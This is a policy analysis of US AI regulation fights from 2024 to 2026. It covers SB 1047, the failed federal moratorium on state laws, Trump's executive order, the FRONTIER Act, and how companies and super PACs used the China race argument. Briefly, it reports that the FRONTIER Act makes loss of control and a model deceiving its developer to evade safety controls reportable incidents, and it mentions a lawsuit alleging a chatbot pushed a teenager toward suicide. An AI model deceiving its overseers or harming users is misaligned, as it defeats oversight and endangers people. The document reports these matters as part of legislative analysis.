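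Anthropic's view is more informative than most, because the company competed directly with both OpenAI and China's developers and would have had to obey the law. It changed its mind during the summer. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators amended it. Its main objection was that the state could punish a company for a poor safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had spent months writing its own plan and found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a real product, so it doubted that a new agency would know which precautions worked. It proposed that companies design and publish their own safety plans, and share liability if defects in a plan led to a catastrophe. With those changes, it expected that the bill would not "impede US competitiveness".

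Legislators accepted about half of this. They removed the Frontier Model Division and reduced the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. On August 21, the date of Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was not certain. Amodei still disliked the mandatory audits, the 72-hour deadline (Anthropic had asked for 15 days) and the power to seek court orders in advance. He thought companies like his could manage the expense, staff time and delay of complying. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

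Anthropic also had an interest, because it already had a safety plan and the bill would have burdened it less than a competitor without one. But it had used the plan in two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company that could afford a $100 million model. None of the opposing letters contains comparable evidence from experience or an estimate of how many weeks of delay the bill would have caused.

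### Would the bill have helped China?

There is little evidence that the bill would have helped China by slowing American developers. The largest companies had already promised to do most of the required testing. If the extra paperwork delayed a release by a month, the developer's research would continue in the meantime. A more serious possibility is that if American companies stopped publishing their models' weights, people who wanted a free model to build on might choose a Chinese one.

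Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models, and one of her two reasons was the shutdown duty. Nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and she thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. Ramaswamy likewise read the summer draft as requiring a "kill switch" in every covered model. The final text rules out that reading, because it limits the duty to training and to models "controlled by a developer". Wiener told Lofgren the same, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee assured open-source programmers that their downloads would contain no kill switch.

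Liability was the better reason. A company that publishes a model's weights can't keep its safeguards in place or cut off people who misuse it, as a company that sells access can. The bill required developers to consider what others might do to a model later, including removing its safeguards. If a model without safeguards could help someone make a biological weapon, selling access to it might still have been lawful, but publishing its weights probably would not have been. Developers could still have lawfully released less capable open models. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, which opposed an earlier version, conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted that open AI near the frontier would gradually be phased out. That forecast is fair if frontier models keep getting more dangerous, though supporters could reply that the bill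 was meant to keep the weights of such models off the internet.

It is less clear that China would have filled the gap. The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open AI, expected heavier rules to "increase reliance on proprietary systems", and the leading companies selling those systems were American. Users could also have chosen American open models that were too cheap to train or too weak for the bill to affect them. But some people need the strongest model they can run on their own machines. If that model were Chinese, SB 1047 would not have stopped them from downloading it.

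On paper, the bill covered Chinese developers too. It defines a developer as anyone who trains a covered model, regardless of location. Wiener told Lofgren that the duties applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were based. Responding to an earlier version of this claim, Ramaswamy said that the text did not tie the duties to doing business in the state, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. On Wiener's reading, a Chinese company selling AI services in California would have had the same duties as Meta, but one that only posted its weights online and did no business in the state would have had none. The bill also would not have covered a developer, Chinese or American, that trained a strong model for less than $100 million.

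The trade groups' fear of foreign models therefore had some merit in one narrow case, where an American company holds back an open model because it is dangerous, a Chinese company out of California's reach publishes one just as good, and users switch. That is a loss for the United States if winning means having the most users, but it could be a gain if winning means having the best models, because Chinese developers would have one fewer American model to learn from. The safety benefit would be small, since a comparable dangerous model would be online anyway. Lofgren and Eshoo similarly argued that weights published in other states would reach California through the internet.

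### Newsom's veto

Newsom did not cite China in explaining his veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risk they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

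Newsom's veto message repeated some of the opponents' themes. He said California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". But he rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His complaint that the bill overlooked smaller models also suggested covering more developers, which neither Ramaswamy nor the Chamber wanted.

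Newsom may have had reasons he left out of his veto message. Pelosi and much of the technology industry had asked for the veto, and a few people who wrote to him or the legislature had mentioned China. But nothing in the message shows that the China argument influenced him. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren also praised the decision on other grounds, calling for rules based on data and for federal action. The bill's focus on size may not have been Newsom's decisive objection, since SB 53, the much narrower law that followed, also selects developers by computing power and revenue.

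## Federal attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought the federal government, not California, should write the rules for AI. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state rules without creating federal ones to replace them. They added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The House passed the package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Members voted on the whole package, so the result shows little about how many wanted the moratorium.

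*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), an analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a proposed ten-year ban on states and cities enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The proposal exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt and general laws that covered AI along with everything else. The House version also exempted criminal penalties, but the Senate version did not.

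Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released that version on June 5. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if its provisions concern the budget. Cruz therefore linked the ban to BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal program to extend broadband. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report from the liberal Center for American Progress, describes how he first mentioned BEAD only in passing, then tightened the link after the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns. The revised text nominally put conditions on $500 million of new money, but Alvarez thinks it probably put funding from the whole program at risk for any state that regulated AI.

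### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium combined the China argument with a complaint about having to follow different rules in different states. At a May 2025 hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

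Supporters of a single federal rule start from the fact that a developer usually sells the same model in every state. Each state law adds a fixed cost, because lawyers have to read it and engineers have to document what it requires. A start-up pays roughly what Google pays for this, with far less revenue to cover it. If two laws differ, the developer can make two versions of the product or follow the stricter law everywhere. If it follows the stricter law, one state's legislature has in effect set policy for the whole country. A company that complies with this year's laws still can't know what next year's will require. No state can solve these problems, because none can stop the others from passing new laws. Congress can, so supporters say that only a single federal rule will work. In their view, competition with China makes the problem more serious, because the costs add up to delays that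 shorten the American lead.

Haykel opposed the moratorium but accepts much of this, and grants that one national rule could spare small companies high compliance costs and help American firms compete abroad. But nobody had shown how large those costs were. They depend more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. If ten states already require the same safety report, an eleventh requiring it adds very little cost. Alvarez also points out that few of the state protections had taken effect in 2025, so the patchwork was still mostly a prediction.

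Sanders and Schneier (2025) write in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that the complaint "rings hollow". They note that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with European rules much heavier than anything the states have passed. The European comparison is good, at least for the big companies, because a firm that already meets stricter rules abroad should lose little time over milder ones at home. The other examples support their argument less. Where a federal safety standard for cars exists, Congress does not let states set a different one, and a federal agency decides which drugs companies may sell. Those industries operate under state rules on top of strong federal ones, but AI companies had no strong federal rules.

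### Preemption with and without a federal standard

Federal preemption would end the patchwork of state AI laws whether it replaced them with a single safety standard or left AI companies with no rules written for AI. The patchwork argument is therefore no reason to prefer one option over the other. Anyone who prefers no standard needs a further reason to think that the rules themselves do harm, and for many supporters of the moratorium that reason was competition with China.

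Alvarez also distinguishes a moratorium from ordinary preemption, which replaces state statutes with a federal one. A moratorium temporarily suspends the states' authority and need not replace it with anything. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium often compared it to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access, but that law concerned one well-defined activity. Cruz and his House colleagues defined AI so broadly that, in Alvarez's view, the ban could have reached virtually any computational tool. They also let private parties sue to enforce it, so a state might have spent years in court over each law.

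Haykel went through laws that states had already enacted and estimated which ones the moratorium would void:

| State law | What it does | Would the moratorium void it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | Bans discriminatory use of AI in employment, and makes employers tell staff when they use it | Likely |
| Utah SB 149 (2024) | Makes businesses disclose, in some cases, that a customer is dealing with generative AI | Likely |
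| Texas HB 4 (2023) | Lets people opt out of automated profiling, as part of a data privacy law | Possibly |
| Maine LD 1585 (2021) | Restricts officials' use of facial recognition | Possibly |
| New Hampshire HB 1688 (2024) | Bars state agencies from using AI to manipulate, discriminate or surveil | Unlikely |

None of these laws would slow the training of a frontier model. The Illinois law might make some employers slower to adopt AI, which matters if winning means wider use of AI. Haykel notes that the moratorium would also have blocked laws like SB 1047 or New York's RAISE Act, which do bear on who builds the best models. So even if the China argument was right about frontier laws, it justified blocking only a small part of what Cruz wanted Congress to block.

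### The Senate vote

Cruz made the most extreme version of the argument on June 28, in an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire. He said a Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be voting "to give a massive gift to communist China" and essentially surrendering the AI race. If America lost the race, he said, China would be the dominant economic power for a generation.

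Cruz also made a historical argument. In the 1990s, President Clinton chose to regulate the internet lightly, Europe regulated it heavily, and American companies pulled ahead. That is some evidence that light regulation helps. But China has been catching up in AI even though, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it has had more AI rules than the United States. Cruz's two examples of harmful state laws were also weak. Newsom had vetoed the California bill, and Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination had not yet taken effect. Cruz objected to the Colorado law mainly because he thought it would make AI into "the left's DEI police", a complaint unrelated to China.

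Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the opposition. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and tried to exempt child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to copy a performer's voice without consent. Critics said the exemptions would not cover any law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day. On the night of June 30 she joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to strike the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1.

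Cruz was among the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium. He listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium", along with Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien note that he left out the Republican governors who had opposed it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, opposed the wider budget bill.

### Why the China argument lost

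Child safety is the best-supported explanation. Blackburn said on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass laws on new technology and that the states were "protecting children in the virtual space". Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Cantwell attacked the compromise on the same ground, calling it "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

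Concern for artists' rights helps explain Blackburn's position, but there is much less evidence that it moved the other senators. Nashville's country music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and Cruz offered to exempt the law because he needed her support. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, still thought the wording put the law at too much risk. Because the compromise depended on Blackburn's support, the state's music industry may have had a large effect on the outcome.

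Federalism mattered most to Republicans outside the Senate. A majority of the party's governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter against the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she couldn't imagine "destroying federalism" in this way. Blackburn's position was less absolute, because she was willing to override the states once Congress had replaced their protections. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* reproduces her statement that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy.

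Hardly any of this disputes the China argument. Skrmetti said he recognized the risks of competition from China and overregulation at home, but he still rejected the moratorium. He and Blackburn could accept that China was close behind and still oppose a ban that threatened so many laws, few of which had any bearing on the race. The moratorium's supporters never connected it to the delay it was supposed to prevent.

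The 99 votes against the moratorium make its defeat look bigger than it was, and they are poor evidence that 99 senators rejected the idea. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, treats them as a judgment against preemption without federal standards. Alvarez, who also opposes such preemption, is more cautious and attributes them to bad drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit the budget rules. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, agreed that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, Republicans voting at four in the morning had no reason to defend a provision that had already lost. The vote is still good evidence that the China argument could not hold the party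 together against these objections.

### The defense bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill Congress passes every year. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language. Trump supported them on social media, warning that state overregulation threatened the investment driving the economy. A defense bill suits an argument about a foreign rival better than a tax bill does, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate. The attempt failed in early December, and the American Civil Liberties Union said Congress had now rejected the policy twice.

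Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He did not name China. He also complained about the patchwork of state laws, about state laws that reach beyond state borders, and about laws that he said put "ideological bias" into models, citing only Colorado's as an example of such bias.

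A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Trump instead told federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general would set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on it would lose part of their BEAD money.
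- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers.
- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress that preempted state laws but spared those on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

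The exemption for child safety suggests that the White House had learned from the Senate vote. Sacks, the AI czar, stressed the exemption at the signing, saying "we're not pushing back on that", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. The disclosure provisions are more relevant to the China argument than anything about bias. Trump asked the Commerce Department to look for disclosure duties that might violate the First Amendment, and California's and New York's frontier laws work mainly by requiring developers to publish and report information.

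### The split among conservatives

The order widened a division that the moratorium had opened. On one side were Cruz, Sacks, Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Vance had wanted to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, and Johnson had warned in June that 50 states "hyper-regulating AI" would have implications for national security. On the other side were Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the populist right, and Governor Ron DeSantis, who wanted Florida to regulate AI itself. Bannon attacked Sacks in a text message to Axios on the day of the order (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025).

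Sanders and Schneier attribute support for preemption to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". That fits Cruz's remarks fairly well, but ideology also worked against preemption. Republicans who distrusted large technology companies, or wanted states to govern themselves, had conservative reasons to oppose Sacks.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a dissent by Dorsey five days after the order. Dorsey accepts that the United States is in a race with China and must win it, but argues that preempting state laws without setting federal standards would not help. China's government can order people to use AI, Dorsey argues, but adoption in the United States depends on people wanting to use it. Only 39% of Americans think AI products do more good than harm, against 83% of people in China, and about 10% of American businesses had adopted AI. In one survey, 81% of respondents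 said they would trust AI more if laws governed its use. Dorsey concludes that removing state protections would lose the race by leaving American AI with too few users, and proposes that Congress pass federal standards before overriding conflicting state laws.

This turns the China argument around without disputing its main premise, which made it useful to Republicans who did not want to seem soft on China. The evidence is weaker than the idea, because what people tell pollsters about trust doesn't reliably predict what they will use. The 83% figure also fits badly with the claim about compulsion, because it measures what people in China think of AI, and people who like a product don't have to be ordered to use it. The argument is also about winning through wider use, and someone who fears that China will build superhuman AI first has little reason to care whether American consumers trust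 chatbots.

Dorsey's political argument is stronger. Dorsey warned that telling voters they must give up protections for their children to beat China was "not a winning message". In a poll taken while Congress was considering the defense bill, 57% of Americans opposed adding AI preemption to it and 19% were in favor.

### What became of the order

The Justice Department created the task force on January 9, 2026. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, but in late May its guidance on what counted as an onerous law was still pending, according to longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). The threat had some effect even without a list, since AI bills in Louisiana stalled after the White House threatened the state's broadband funding. It was less effective elsewhere, and by June states were "increasingly" doing what Trump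 had warned them against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

In the main court case, Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to overturn Colorado's discrimination law, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit on April 24. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products treated people of different races and sexes, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. This claim had nothing to do with China. In the press release, however, an assistant attorney general said that success in the "AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation.

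On May 14, before any judge had ruled on the suit, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that mostly requires companies to give people notice. That left the suit with nothing to challenge. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Legislators had also amended the law before the suits, so federal pressure may have been only part of the reason. xAI has been less successful in California, where it asked a federal court to block a state law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. It lost at the first stage, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

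On July 1, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement that treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, and at the end of November it was still unclear whether any court would accept the theory. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, an earlier analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress itself overrode the states. Without a statute, the administration has to find grounds against each state law separately and then persuade a judge. Even if it wins every case, a legislature can pass a new law the next year, so this route can't produce the single national rule that the patchwork argument calls for.

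### Bills with a federal standard

Only Congress could make that rule, and during 2026 some of its members began to offer a safety standard in exchange for it. On March 20, the White House had sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC called "light on protection". In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change afterward among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt the state laws that addressed them.

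In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to be open about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and it provided for independent organizations to verify their work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, states would have lost power over model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws was so broad that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

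Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July with Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among the cosponsors. It focuses on the largest developers and would require them to publish risk plans, undergo independent audits and report incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model, a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). States could not add new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws.

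Several of these duties were in SB 1047, which Cruz had described as crippling for American AI. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte presented them as a way to ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI". If a federally required audit would not cause the United States to lose the AI race to China, the same audit required by California probably would not either. The remaining objection to a patchwork of state laws is that several states might require different audits, which is a reasonable case for a single standard regardless of competition with China.

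The bill made little progress in 2026. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won the House in the November midterm elections, and on November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption". This would set a federal minimum that every state must meet, but states could keep stronger laws, as California long did with its car emissions rules under the Clean Air Act. The July text instead sets a ceiling that states may not exceed in its three areas.

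A federal floor would reduce the differences between state laws but not end them, so companies would get little of the uniformity they want from a federal law. California could still require more than the federal government does, and New York could require something different again. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law that is stricter on audits but looser on reporting counts as "more protective".

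Republicans can no longer expect to pass a ceiling on their own terms after January 2027. Democrats can't impose a floor on their own either. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill has to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance for a modest compromise. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws stay in force, and the administration is left with its lawsuits and its control over broadband funding.

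## Companies that used the argument while lobbying

On March 13, 2025, ten weeks before the House passed its moratorium on state AI laws, OpenAI asked the White House for protection from those laws. It made the request in a 15-page response to the Trump administration's call for proposals for an AI Action Plan, its national strategy. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He cited R1, a model DeepSeek had released in January, as evidence, though he conceded that it was at best on par with several American models.

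Lehane used the rivalry to support five requests:

| Request | Connection to China | What OpenAI stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preempt state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | Relief from state safety rules and liability |
| Loosen export rules for friendly countries, keep them strict for China | Other countries should build on American AI | More customers abroad |
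| Protect training on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same material without permission | Free training data and a stronger position in court |
| Support data centers and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects China backs | Cheaper capital and faster permits |
| Speed up government use of AI | China has ambitious targets for its own agencies and military | Federal contracts |

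Under the preemption proposal, companies that chose to work with the Commerce Department on testing and national security would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. Because the federal arrangement was entirely voluntary, a company could have escaped a state's safety duties without taking on equivalent federal ones. Lehane acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress.

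He counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures, but his submission did not estimate how much any of them would delay OpenAI. The China argument depends on such an estimate. He did give figures for federal security approval of cloud software, which he wrote took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent.

Lehane's boldest claim was that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on everything and American companies lose fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. This is partly plausible, because more data generally makes better models and Chinese developers may well ignore American copyright. But without fair use, American companies could still buy licenses for much of the material. The dispute is largely about whether they or the authors should bear the cost, and a government that thought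 the data vital to national security could pay the authors itself. OpenAI was defending lawsuits from The New York Times and other copyright holders when Lehane suggested that the government consider weighing in on such cases.

### Altman before the Senate

When Sam Altman warned senators about China in May 2023, he also asked for an agency to license the most powerful models. Leach notes that Altman appealed to the interests of small businesses too, which is hard to reconcile with the largest companies' practice of buying start-ups or hiring away their founders.

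Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that American AI must not be "slowed down" by ill-considered rules. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, saw a notable shift in posture since the earlier hearing, with Altman and three other executives urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Senator Cantwell asked all four whether they needed the federal standards agency NIST to support developing standards. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft said yes. But Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

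Altman may have sincerely changed his mind, since Chinese models had improved a great deal in two years and someone who thought the American lead was shrinking might reasonably become less willing to risk it. The change also suited OpenAI, which now had a sympathetic White House to lobby. He had cited China when asking for government help long before the contest was close. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.

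Even in 2025, OpenAI described the race differently depending on the area of competition. Lehane told Fox Business that the United States was winning on talent and chips, while China had moved very quickly on energy (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*). If he was right, competition with China is a much better reason to build power plants than to block state safety laws.

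### Nvidia and Anthropic

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race". He complained that American states might produce 50 different sets of rules, while China was subsidizing the energy its developers used. Nvidia soon published a softer statement in which he described China as "nanoseconds behind" and urged America to win over developers around the world.

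Nvidia stood to gain from both halves of this message. It sells chips to nearly every large American developer, so rules that slowed those developers could reduce its sales. Export limits, which Nvidia called "misguided" according to Transformer, kept it from selling its best chips in China. In December, Trump said Nvidia could export its H200 processors there if it paid a 25% fee on the sales. Babic and Wong (2026) report that many critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused him of "selling out" national security.

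Like Sacks, Huang can consistently favor selling chips to a rival if winning means having the most users. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have more reason to build on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, and other countries might follow. But by that definition, a state law about how OpenAI tests its largest model hardly affects who wins. The energy subsidies aren't a reason to repeal such a law either.

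Anthropic cited the same rivalry but asked for nearly the opposite. Its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. If the United States tightens its export controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. If it doesn't, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains influence by selling cheap systems abroad and using AI widely at home.

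Anthropic bases its case on chips, citing an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting computing power in foreign data centers, and using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. Anthropic therefore asked the government to close gaps in export controls, spend more on enforcing the controls, make this kind of distillation clearly illegal, and promote exports of American AI.

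These requests would also help Anthropic by weakening its Chinese competitors, protecting its models from cheap imitation and finding it customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at an event in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Su of AMD, which unlike Anthropic makes such chips, disagreed and saw an opportunity to spread American technology, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

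Anthropic's paper treats a close contest as a danger to safety, but it doesn't make the China argument as such, because it doesn't ask anyone to reject a safety rule. Anthropic argues that companies level with a rival will be tempted to release models without enough testing, and that governments will hesitate to regulate them. A long lead would give both more time. But none of Anthropic's three requests would require an American company to use that time for safety, so the benefit depends on later laws or the companies' restraint. Babic and Wong criticize Amodei for stressing safety at home while promoting a story of an arms race abroad.

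The paper also weakens one premise of the China argument. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic believes, the share of their progress that comes from the leader (d) is high, and an American delay would shorten the lead by less than the length of the delay. Cutting off distillation would lower d, but Anthropic expects its measures to lengthen the lead as well. Even if d were zero, a six-month delay would leave six months of a 12-month lead.

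Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that the companies gave the White House very different advice. They could agree that China was a serious rival and still disagree about what to do, usually favoring policies that would help their own business.

### Build American AI and its influencers

Build American AI took the message about China to the public. It is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). When it launched in August 2025, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

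Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements, mainly to persuade people that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI.

In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that spread the group's message about China. Pixel Envy's commentary *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the passage. Lorenz learned of the campaign because SM4, the agency running it, made her an offer. An SM4 employee said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress as a serious risk to Americans. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarizes Wired's findings,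 lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested subjects.

Viewers therefore might not have known that a video was an advertisement, and those who did couldn't have looked up who funded the group behind it. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) condemned the undisclosed posts and the group's courting of "left-of-center" influencers. The headline is imprecise about the funding, because Brockman and Lonsdale donated as individuals, which is not the same as OpenAI or Palantir giving money.

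Someone alarmed by a video about Chinese AI and data privacy might want stricter rules for every AI company, so the video alone isn't a case against regulation. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, made that case in remarks to the New York Post. He accused people who warn of AI disasters of ignoring the main consequence of their campaign, "that America will fall behind in the global AI race".

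Paid posts also promoted the opposite approach to China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) followed tracking links from posts on X to a marketing company called Urban Legend. It identified at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid. Some praised the sale of H200 chips to China, and a few warned about AI's dangers. One post was labeled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, but most had no label. The links are good evidence that Urban Legend organized the campaigns, but they don't show that Nvidia paid for any of them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

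### Money in the 2026 elections

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. The group's leaders said state laws like his would slow American progress and allow China to win.

They used the China argument much less with voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One super PAC, Leading the Future, had received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to a committee aimed at Democrats and $20 million to one aimed at Republicans. The first committee praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and the second called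 a candidate in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI, and many of the others didn't either. The group had enough money to use the China argument everywhere, which suggests that its strategists didn't expect it to win votes.

Anthropic paid for much of the opposition, giving $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules and, like Build American AI, can keep its donors secret. Koltai found that Public First Action passed $15.4 million to a committee for Democrats and $7.9 million to one for Republicans. He also found that these committees ran advertisements for and against Trump's politics without mentioning AI. As with SB 1047, Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules. Pixel Envy describes the contest as a fight between OpenAI's side and Anthropic's over who writes the rules, and observes that both sides treat Chinese AI as a threat.

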